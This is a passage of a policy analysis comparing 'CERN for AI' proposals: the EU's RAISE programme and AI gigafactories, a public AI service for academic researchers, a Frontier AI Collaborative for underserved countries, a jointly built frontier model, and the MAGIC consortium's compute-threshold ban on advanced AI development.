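The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on each important release, and the Member Representative Board would approve it. The proposal does not define a qualified firm or specify who would decide which firms qualify. It ties licences to funding, which would favour large companies, and does not include universities among the licensees. Scientists would presumably have to buy access to a licensed model from one of the firms.

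The blueprint sets criteria for programmes and a procedure for approving their directors, but it gives no rule for choosing researchers. Programmes must serve the mission, aim for large results and tackle problems that nobody else is likely to take on. A director could give grants to, and work with, anyone who might help solve the programme's problem. A biologist in Lisbon who wanted computing time would have to interest a director, with no published standard to meet and no right of appeal if refused.

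This discretion is an advantage of the ARPA model, because a good director can back an unknown researcher within days, while a committee might take months and choose someone safer. The discretion is harder to defend when the institution holds most of Europe's public compute, because a rejected researcher would have few other places to go. A director also needs to have heard of someone before inviting them, which favours people at well-known laboratories. CERN's scientific committees are slower, but applicants know where to send a proposal and who will judge it.

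### RAISE

The Commission's main effort to fulfil its promise is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. RAISE links existing laboratories, data and computing centres and will not have a new institute. According to Science|Business (2025), Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said it would give "world-class, large-scale AI" to a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome.

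The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which is about 0.3 per cent of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for, but the Commission wants to expand RAISE from 2028. The planned grants include €30 million for foundation models (large models that others can adapt) in fields such as materials science and climate, €32 million for laboratory automation and €30 million for a doctoral network. ERA Portal Austria (2025) adds that researchers will get dedicated access to the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

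RAISE distributes this money through Horizon Europe, whose rules largely determine who can receive it. Applicants usually need at least three organisations from three different EU or associated countries, and independent experts score their proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan. This gives researchers a published standard, which the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint lacks. But the process is slow. Science|Business reported in November 2025 that most of the projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained that Horizon projects still running at the time had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and had little freedom to change them.

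Others doubted that RAISE had a definite form. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, went to three sessions about it and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". The heads of two associations of research universities were more positive, but both wanted more money for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. That would require quick decisions, but in *The RAISE trilemma* the think tank expects important ones to need the support of at least 14 member states.

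In October 2026 the Commission began asking companies and foundations to contribute models, compute, data or training to RAISE. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and the drug company Sanofi were among the first to make pledges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Mistral is also working with CERN itself on what the two describe as the largest foundation model in physics.

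Google's pledge has the clearest access rule. BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources* reports that up to 200 European researchers will be able to use tools such as AlphaFold 3, which models the structure of molecules, and will share $3 million in cloud credits. The Commission will choose the researchers independently of Google. Google told the news agency AFP that they will come from among RAISE's existing beneficiaries, according to Newsbeast's *Η Google παρέχει σε 200 Ευρωπαίους ερευνητές πρόσβαση στα προηγμένα μοντέλα*.

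Under this arrangement, Google owns the models, but a public body chooses who uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the users themselves in their own programmes for trusted users. The public body might therefore choose a scientist who has no commercial value to Google. But Google still decides which models to offer and for how long. The offer is also small, with credits averaging $15,000 for each of 200 researchers, and most of the tools are specialised scientific models rather than frontier AI. A researcher who does not win a RAISE grant also seems to lose the chance to use these tools.

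### The AI gigafactories

The EU is investing much more in the gigafactories, data centres where companies, universities and public authorities will be able to train and run advanced models. The Commission opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026 and plans to support up to seven sites. It expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

The €30 billion total is almost what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for their whole institution. But two-thirds would be private money, and the total would fund up to seven separate businesses. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Europe could therefore spend roughly the cost of a CERN for AI on compute without setting up a joint laboratory or training a shared frontier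 model.

Much of the money is also uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed. That matches the EU grants available in the first phase of construction, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* (2026). The EU would pay most of its share only in the second phase, and participating states would match its contribution.

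| | Medium-sized sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Latest deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

According to ITPro, the size requirements are based on Europe's most powerful existing AI Factory, one of 19 smaller EU-backed centres. A medium-sized site must start with at least as many advanced chips as that centre has now and later triple its capacity. A large site must eventually reach at least four times the centre's level. Even so, the estimated minimum cost of each gigafactory, €4–5 billion, is well under half that of the $13 billion cluster OpenAI and Microsoft were planning near Atlanta in 2025.

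The call requires prospective builders to bid as a consortium or project company, which can include firms, public bodies and investors. EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, will assess the bids. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026), EuroHPC and the participating states will then jointly buy computing time from the winners. Eighteen states, all EU members, had agreed to do so by the end of July. The other nine EU members, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, had not.

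The states and EuroHPC will presumably decide who gets the computing hours they buy, and the operators will sell the rest to other customers. A university laboratory could therefore get compute through a public allocation or a commercial contract, but neither would give it access to Mythos or any other closed model.

European governments would also still depend on foreign suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following a trade deal between the EU and the United States. Once a centre has its chips, its owners can run it without seeking US approval for each user, which is an advantage over renting access to an American model. But adding or replacing chips would depend on American suppliers and export policy.

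The timetable has slipped several times. Officials had hoped to select the sites by the end of 2025. The original deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids moved to 3 December for the large sites, and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the November delay "very regrettable", but said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027. They would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating, so researchers may not be using the first gigafactory until late 2028.

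### One site or many

Hoos and Irgens say that neither RAISE nor the gigafactories are a CERN for AI, and accuse the Commission of "playing with words". Besides objecting to the number of sites, they argue that RAISE, unlike CERN, has no treaty behind it and is mostly a bundle of research grants that the Commission can redesign with each new programme. Each CERN member state also sends a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body, and scientists from many countries work there together for a time before taking what they have learned home.

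People on the Commission's side had defended a distributed design well before Hoos and Irgens wrote. In April 2024 a Commission source told Science|Business that EU states would find it hard to agree on one location because AI was so sensitive. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the scientific advisers, thought a single physical institute was outdated now that people work from home, and said a distributed one would bring every part of Europe on board. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the group behind the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, noted that most of CERN's scientists are based elsewhere. According to Science|Business' *Commission to adopt AI in science strategy on October 7*, Russo later said that, after talking with the scientific community, the Commission thought it best to strengthen and connect what Europe already had instead of building new infrastructure.

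The contest for gigafactories supports the Commission source's political judgement. Virkkunen said the Commission had expected interest from four or five groups but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. With so many rivals, a plan for one site would leave most governments paying for a laboratory in another country. But the contest also weakens the argument, because the EU is about to turn down most of those locations. If states can accept a competition with up to seven winners, they might accept one with a single winner, provided the losers got something else in return.

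The blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations includes a compromise of this kind. Sensitive work and in-house teams would be based at one central site, while other programmes and several computing hubs would be spread across the member countries. This is more promising than either extreme. Grobert and Koski are right that compute does not have to be near its users, because researchers can use a distant computer almost as easily as a near one. Hoos's case for a central site is stronger for teams building a frontier model together and for secrets, which are easier to guard in one place.

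Even this compromise would fall short of Hoos and Irgens's description of CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues want private money and a board made up only of political representatives. They also recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, instead of a new treaty, because it would be faster to set up. EuroHPC, which has this legal form, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while governments usually take years to set up an international organisation. A treaty would protect the laboratory better against a change of mind in Brussels, but by the time enough parliaments had ratified it, the original plan and budget might be badly out of date.

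Even if the institution starts quickly, it may still be unable to do its job. According to EU auditors cited by Petropoulos and colleagues, EuroHPC had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment round. EuroHPC blamed the difficulty of finding specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues want their institution to avoid the limits on pay and nationality that EuroHPC imposed on itself.

### Switzerland

Switzerland has hosted CERN since the 1950s, partly because its neutrality made the laboratory acceptable to everyone. It also has two leading technical universities and, in early 2025, had the world's seventh most powerful supercomputer. It would be an obvious member of a European CERN for AI on scientific grounds.

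Von der Leyen told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success. A Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries, and that the reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, said he expected Swiss access to depend "solely on political choices".

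Talks on a general agreement between Switzerland and the EU collapsed in 2021, and Swiss universities returned to European research programmes only in January 2025, as relations improved. Rizzoli feared that the universities could lose their place again if a new agreement failed. He also pointed out that the EU already keeps non-members out of some projects in strategic fields such as cybersecurity, so it could exclude Switzerland from AI projects even while relations were good. The Swiss government had done little to press its case. Its communications ministry said it was "generally open" to taking part but was not in concrete talks.

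Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because the Commission had not yet settled where the work would happen and already valued Switzerland as a research partner. The centre's blueprint would make Switzerland a founding member with a vote. Under RAISE, Swiss researchers can apply for grants as long as Switzerland remains associated with Horizon Europe and the call is open to it. But Switzerland was not among the 18 states that had agreed by July 2026 to buy computing time from the gigafactories.

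Non-EU companies may find it easier than non-EU governments to take part in the gigafactories. Nscale, a British computing firm, has joined Telia, Nokia and others in a bid to build one across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. If the bid succeeds, Nscale will help run the gigafactory, but the UK is not one of the 18 buyers, so British universities will have no government representing them when the public computing hours are shared out.

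## A worldwide laboratory or model-sharing body

The European designs would mainly serve researchers in the countries that pay for them. Other proposals are meant for scientists in general, or for societies that AI companies have little commercial reason to serve. These proposals range from a public version of the services companies already sell to a laboratory that would train its own frontier model and share it with its member states.

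### A public service for scientists

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. It used an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than its best public model. The physicist Matt Strassler, writing on the science blog collection Planet Musings (2026), explains that OpenAI proved a fact about the equations' solutions by finding a counterexample, and that early rumours that it had solved the equations themselves were wrong. The proof relied on an assumption that some would dispute, and there was controversy over whether OpenAI had improperly used other mathematicians' work.

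In response to the announcement, Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, called for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. His essay, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), appeared on the blog of fellow mathematician Terence Tao. Under the proposal, researchers would use chat and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) running on a large stock of public compute. Basic use would be free, but researchers would have to apply to use many agents working together or much more compute.

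Koukoulopoulos has four objections to leaving frontier AI with a few companies. First, some research uses confidential or even classified data, so researchers need strong protection and somebody to hold responsible for a leak. Second, unpublished ideas are sensitive. A mathematician who types a half-finished proof into a company's model has to trust that no later system will reproduce it or build on it. Third, companies gain from quick, spectacular results, while science needs careful checking, proper credit and explanations that people can follow. Fourth, the best models are not available by subscription, and only researchers whom an AI company employs or picks as collaborators can use them.

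Some evidence supports this last complaint. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, disclosed in a September post also carried by Planet Musings that OpenAI gives him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models after release. It has never paid him, and his head start is typically only a few days. Strassler describes a more serious problem. He writes that some scientists are getting AI tools through personal connections, which creates "haves and have-nots", and he complains of a secretive, invitation-only meeting at a physics institute in California. He admits that much of his post is half-baked opinion, but Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* had already observed in August that unreleased models give researchers inside the companies a significant advantage.

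A public service could address the objection about privacy much more easily than the one about unequal access. A group of universities could run an open-weight model on public machines and promise never to train on anyone's questions. But a public body that buys subscriptions gets only the models companies choose to sell, and the Navier–Stokes model was not among them. To offer a model that capable, governments would have to train one themselves or persuade a company to share one it had not released.

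Koukoulopoulos also worries about young researchers such as Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving the record for how close together infinitely many pairs of prime numbers must lie. Her result was the first advance in more than a decade, but AI-assisted efforts beat it within days. Public access would have given a similar tool to her and to everyone else working on the problem, so her record might have fallen just as quickly.

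Koukoulopoulos looks to the European Union and Canada for funding, as the two were drawing closer when he wrote. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to its own AI compute, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The full commitment is little more than €1 billion, a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a European frontier laboratory. He also cites RAISE and the EU's gigafactories. This funding could pay for a good public service that runs existing models, but probably not for a rival to OpenAI.

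Even that service would have to ration its compute. Google's pledge to RAISE comes to $15,000 of cloud credits per researcher. If a public service spent that much per person each year, Canada's C$1 billion for supercomputers, spread over five years, would support roughly 10,000 people, fewer than the about 12,400 users at CERN alone. Many researchers would need far less than $15,000, but a single project with hundreds of agents might need far more.

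The panel that judged applications for large projects would also have to decide quickly. CERN's committees can work slowly because nobody else is about to build the same detector. A mathematics panel that met twice a year might award compute for a problem that a company had solved in the meantime.

More access could also worsen a shortage of people who can check AI-written papers. OpenAI released hundreds of these papers on 6 October, and Strassler doubts that the world has enough experts to check them all and turn them into something others can use. He fears that tens of thousands a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt. A public service for thousands of academics would add to the backlog unless it also paid people to read the papers.

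Gowers describes an arrangement that would deal with this directly. Companies would not use their internal models on major problems until a representative body of mathematicians decided that having a solution was worth more than the understanding people would gain by working towards it themselves. He raises this only to compare possible futures, and he thinks a flood of answers is more likely. Still, a public laboratory could apply a version of this to its own compute, giving the large grants to problems whose answers people wanted and had time to study.

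Mathematicians also lack knowledge of what the tools are and how people use them, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, treats as a separate issue from access. He would allow mathematicians to treat a result differently if somebody got it just by telling an agent to solve the problem. A public institution could require its users to publish their prompts and the compute they used once a result was out, while a company often has commercial reasons to keep both secret.

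### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Koukoulopoulos's proposal is meant for people who already have a university post and a research problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on societies that could gain a great deal from AI but lack the money, infrastructure or training to use it. The paper's eleven authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the four institutions they outline is a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them. Because training is so expensive, Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build suitable models.

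They give several reasons why the market might neglect these users. A commercial model may handle some languages badly, reflect the wrong values or work poorly in places its developers never considered. Rural clinics may be unable to afford a price that is trivial for a London bank. Companies that fear imitators also limit how deeply outsiders can work with a model, which can prevent useful adaptations. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, set fairer prices, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people needed.

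Ho and colleagues compare such a body with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination in low-income countries. It also uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product on agreed terms before it exists. A similar promise might get a company to build a medical model that works well in Hausa or Amharic, if hospitals using those languages could not pay enough on their own.

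The comparison with vaccines is helpful for buying access to AI but less so for sharing it. A vaccine does one job, and a health ministry can use the number of children to estimate how many doses it needs. Nobody can estimate demand for a general-purpose model in the same way, because each user finds new uses for it. A donor therefore knows roughly what paying for a million doses will achieve, but not what paying for a million hours of a model will achieve.

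Another of their comparisons is to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. The comparison looks more relevant since June 2026, when the US government shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models. A shared reserve of AI access might have let some of those users keep working, but a reserve made up of contracts with American companies would have failed the same day. To be useful in such a case, the Collaborative would have to hold weights outside the supplier's country or have its own model.

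Ho and colleagues give the Collaborative a second, more speculative purpose of reducing the dangers of competition between states. It could offer its technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. If a neutral group had strong models, each country might be less afraid of falling behind. The Collaborative could also use its models for protection, such as by studying new threats early or repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since done some of that repair work, though an international body might have picked more partners from small countries.

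### Why access alone may bring little

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacles to underserved people benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". Their proposed Collaborative would need to understand each country's needs, pay for education and infrastructure, and help local firms use the technology, all of which would be expensive. They think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread AI's benefits, but they question whether it would do more for poor communities than other kinds of development spending.

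Suppose the Collaborative gives a frontier model to the laboratory that wants a cattle vaccine, and the laboratory uses it to find a promising design within a week. The laboratory still needs reagents, animals for trials, a regulator who can judge the results and a factory to make the doses. Farmers then need vets and refrigerators. If the country lacks most of these, a better model saves a few months at the start of a process that stops later anyway, and the same money might have done more good if spent on refrigerators.

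This objection is more serious for some forms of access than others, and it applies most strongly to compute. Sending AI chips to a country without reliable electricity, water for cooling or people to run a data centre would achieve little for now. Reserving subsidised computing time in an existing data centre abroad would help sooner, although somebody would have to check that the intended users received it. Running a model from shared weights requires the same machines and engineers. The missing infrastructure matters much less for users who only send queries to a model hosted elsewhere, because they need only a phone or computer, a connection and some idea of what to ask.

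The skills barrier is probably also lower than when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023. A nurse can now describe a problem in ordinary words, and the model can write the software or explain the method, at least in languages it handles well. That helps with work whose product is information, such as teaching, translation or a first opinion on a scan, but producing vaccines still requires a factory. A sensible Collaborative would therefore start with uses that need little besides the model, and leave the rest to bodies that can also pay for equipment such as refrigerators. The UN's capacity-building plans start instead with training and infrastructure.

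Ho and colleagues also worry about spreading dangerous capabilities. They say the Collaborative may need to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or require members to join a governance regime first. Eligibility would then depend partly on conduct and administrative capacity. A poor country with a weak government could lack the capacity to qualify even if it had no bad intentions, so the Collaborative might be hardest to join for the countries whose people need it most.

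### Distributing a jointly built model

A more ambitious plan, which some researchers on compute policy call a "CERN for Frontier AI", would have states train frontier models together. No company would then make decisions that affect everyone, and the members could stop before the next stage if one of them had serious safety concerns. Supporters point out that rivals have shared big scientific projects before. The United States, China and Russia are among the seven funders of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. States that distrust each other could raise their contributions in matching steps, and the more a state put into the shared project, the less it would have left for a secret one of the same size.

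Once the laboratory had a model, it would have to decide how to share it. It could offer structured access to businesses and other users in all the participating countries. All of them would then depend on one set of machines and on the government of the country where those machines were located, which could cut off foreign users as the US government did in June.

Another option is to transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. The licensee could run a national service or train the model further for local needs, and a dispute with the laboratory would not cut off the whole country. However, every licensee would need extremely strong security. If each had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be about 10% with ten licensees and 63% with a hundred. The laboratory would also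 no longer have control over who uses the model. A licensee close to its government might refuse to serve the government's critics, or offer a poor service because it had no competitor.

The laboratory could also publish a model's weights once the risks seemed low enough, perhaps after better models had appeared. Nobody would then have to choose the users, and people in countries outside the project would benefit too. But publication is irreversible, and users would get a model that was no longer at the frontier. The delay may matter very little to a teacher or a clinic, but it would matter much more to a mathematician competing with an AI company's internal model.

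The laboratory could use these options in sequence. It could let users query a model in the model's first year, license it to a few holders in the second and make it public in the third. This order leaves the irreversible step until last and gives countries without a licensee a date when they would get the model. It would only work if the laboratory kept training new models, because otherwise it would soon have no current model that was still secret.

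### Who builds, pays and chooses

| | CERN for AI-assisted science | Frontier AI Collaborative | CERN for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the model | A publicly funded effort | AI companies under contract, or the Collaborative | The member states together |
| Who pays | Governments, perhaps starting with the EU and Canada | Member states and development programmes | The member states |
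| Who gets access | Academic researchers | Underserved societies | Users in member states, and everyone if it publishes the weights |
| Who chooses users | Nobody for basic use; whoever judges applications for large projects | Probably the Collaborative and its local partners | The laboratory, or a licensee in each country |
| When demand exceeds capacity | Applications for large projects; probably quotas for basic use | Prices, but no rule for a queue | Each service rations its own compute; published weights need no central queue |

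Planners have given the last row the least attention, though it would affect much of users' experience. A service that is free or cheap, and useful for almost anything, will run out of compute. Its managers can then raise the price, make people wait, give everyone the same allowance or choose the best projects.

Each of these methods favours some users over others. Higher prices favour users with rich employers, even if the poorest pay less. A queue favours people whose work can wait, which excludes those responding to an epidemic. Equal allowances are simple and hard to abuse, but they give a team modelling a new virus no more than a student editing an essay. Choosing by merit, as CERN does, tends to reward people who already have a record.

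A mixture would probably work best, with a small equal allowance of compute for everybody, a competition for most of the large grants and a reserve for emergencies. In a worldwide body, members would fight politically over the proportions, because a larger equal allowance would move compute towards populous countries and a larger competition would move it towards those with strong universities. They would do better to agree on the proportions before buying the machines.

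### Doubts about the CERN model

Chatham House considers a worldwide CERN for AI mainly as a laboratory for safety research. The laboratory might negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. It might also bring in researchers from countries that lack compute. It could supply what profit-seeking companies may neglect, such as benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Intergovernmental status and direct public funding would make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory.

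That protection is limited because an international broker could still lose early access to American models at the White House's request, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, unless the United States had promised by treaty to allow that access. Such a promise would probably be more useful to the broker than its own building.

Chatham House also argues that the best safety research may happen next to the people who build the models, and that an institute could draw researchers away from them. Some harms appear only once people use a system, so laboratory tests would miss them. Large companies, with far more resources, might come to dominate the institute. Most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, whose rivalry arguably makes a new worldwide institution harder to found than CERN was after the Second World War. Chatham House thinks the idea is credible for parts of AI safety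 research, but warns that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, supports the idea. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses feasibility and fits the incentives of companies and nations. The European blueprint partly provides such a plan for one continent, but it would be much harder to produce one for a body in which the United States and China both had a say.

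*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, urges people to push for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency instead. A comment below it, written with the help of Anthropic's Claude, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the "CERN for AI" label for completely different things. This confusion lets a government endorse a "CERN for AI" in a speech without committing itself to a frontier model, a research grant or anything in between.

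In a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of an earlier CERN for AI proposal reports having "moved away from" a public effort to compete directly with the leading companies. The commenter is also sceptical of relying on open models, because independent tests show them falling further behind the frontier than their developers' own results suggest. If that is right, a public service built on open-weight models would protect researchers' privacy but leave them with the weaker tools Koukoulopoulos complains about. The commenter still advises Europe to build more compute.

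CERN itself has chosen a narrower project. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the two plan to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions, and that it should replace some of the specialised programs physicists now use to reconstruct events and identify particles. CERN wants to share the results with the whole physics community, but neither side has given a budget or a date. CERN could make this deal partly because it holds about a million terabytes of experimental data that an AI company cannot get anywhere else. Mathematicians have much less to offer such a company because they publish their theorems.

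## A single consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI

A laboratory that trained frontier models for its member states would still have to compete with companies that can outspend it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose ending that competition by having states ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one international facility, whose members would share the benefits. Supporters later promoted the plan as the Multilateral AGI Consortium, keeping the acronym.

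MAGIC would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states. It would aim to prevent existential risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control and causes human extinction. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no agreed definition, and cite OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Their ban would not need an agreed definition, because it depends on how much computation a developer uses.

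Many plans for governing AI rely on tests of finished models. Hausenloy and colleagues think such tests come too late, because a system's abilities may grow rapidly during training. They want somebody to watch the training and stop it at the first sign of danger. That is a good argument for inspectors, who could work in several companies' data centres. The case for a single facility depends more on competition, since a developer that fears losing to a rival will be reluctant to stop training even when its own tests give worrying results.

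### The ban on other developers

Member states would outlaw any training run above a set amount of computation. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform during training. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They also outline a system with two limits. Developers that crossed the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would face audits, reporting duties and closer monitoring by their own government. Crossing the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default. Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a figure for the lower limit.

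A threshold of 10²⁴ operations is low by current standards. A thousand Nvidia H100s, among the best chips available in 2023, could do that much computation in about a month. Training today's leading models almost certainly takes far more, so the ban would now shut down the whole frontier industry.

Each member state would order the cloud providers in its territory to block training runs above the limit, and the members would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues believe this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That is plausible for a start-up that rents machines from Amazon, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself. A government with a secret data centre would have no provider to report it.

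In the longer term, members would also keep a directory of advanced AI chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment that makes them. The restrictions would apply to states outside MAGIC and to members that broke the rules. Chips are a sensible target because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher cited by Hausenloy and colleagues, estimated in 2023 that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

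Better algorithms would gradually weaken these controls, because developers would need less computation to reach the same ability. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit over time. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. A hundred H100s could perform that much computation in little more than a day. Inspectors would then have to watch many universities and ordinary firms, and the promise to leave most AI research alone would be hard to keep.

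### Work inside the facility

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They would first redesign such models so that people could understand how they worked and know their limits in advance, rather than move straight to a larger model as a company might. If they produced a provably safe model with the same abilities, they would slowly make it more capable. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

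The consortium might try cognitive emulation, which aims to make a system's limits predictable by imitating human-like reasoning. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs. They also expect these systems to be slower or less capable, a drawback some researchers call a "safety tax". Customers in an open market would prefer faster or more capable products even if they were less safe, which is one reason the proposal would ban advanced AI development outside the consortium.

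Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. This would make it less open than CERN, which is also internationally funded.

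The facility would have no connection to the internet. Guards, cameras and biometric checks would protect it, and each scientist would know only part of the work. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would also have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

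They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. This is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. MAGIC would recruit from rival states, so it would probably have more employees with divided loyalties.

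These conditions might also put off good researchers. The chance to do work that was illegal everywhere else would be a strong attraction, but researchers who joined MAGIC would give up much of their privacy and their later careers. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre could slow safety research, because varied groups tend to make faster progress. They suggest an alternative network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to guard.

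### What members would receive

Members would mainly receive finished products. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first to be scientific discoveries made with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. They mention extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and they hope for a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check that each discovery was safe to release. It could then share the discovery with every member at almost no extra cost, because it would be information.

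The laboratory that wants a cattle vaccine could therefore receive a design for one, but only if MAGIC had decided to work on the relevant disease. The proposal includes no way for a country to request that work.

Companies outside MAGIC could still develop narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, and the cattle laboratory could train its own small model on virus data. However, the limit on computation would apply regardless of purpose, so even a specialised scientific model would be illegal if it needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

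| Question | What the MAGIC proposal includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries could join? | All of them, perhaps led at first by the US and China | Conditions other than enforcing the ban; how to expel a member |
| Who would govern? | Member states, under a treaty | Votes, contributions, and who appoints the director |
| How would members divide the benefits? | "Equitably" | Whether by state, population, need or payment |
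| Who could work there? | Experts who pass a rigorous selection | Who selects them; national quotas |
| Could outside researchers use it? | In some versions, through a remote "compute bank" | Who qualifies; whether they could send questions to the model |
| Could the model ever leave? | Members might deploy systems that MAGIC considered safe | Whether they would get the weights or a service |

"Equitably" could mean that every member state gets the same share, in which case Estonia would receive about a thousand times as much per person as India. It could also mean that shares follow population, but then the rich countries that presumably paid for the facility would get a small part of what it earned. The choice of rule matters little for a vaccine design, which every country can have at once, and far more for money. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that general-purpose systems would eventually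 automate a large fraction of economic work, and that members would then need to share the profits.

The MAGIC proposal cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) as a precedent for sharing medicines with poorer countries. TRIPS is an awkward precedent because it mainly obliges members to protect patents, including those on drugs, and poorer countries have had to rely on its exceptions to make or import cheap copies. A MAGIC treaty that promised fair access only in general terms could lead to similar disputes with much higher stakes.

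The lack of a voting rule is at least as serious. Unlike CERN's Convention and the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, the MAGIC proposal provides no way to tell who would win a disagreement. Members would have to decide when a model was safe enough to enlarge, and a majority of small states might well disagree with the United States or China.

The proposal is slightly clearer about staff selection. MAGIC would consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, and would aim for international representation "as possible". Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide recruitment and tight security are in tension. They propose that many countries take part in the ban but few people take part in the most sensitive research. A country could therefore be a full member of MAGIC without any of its citizens working there.

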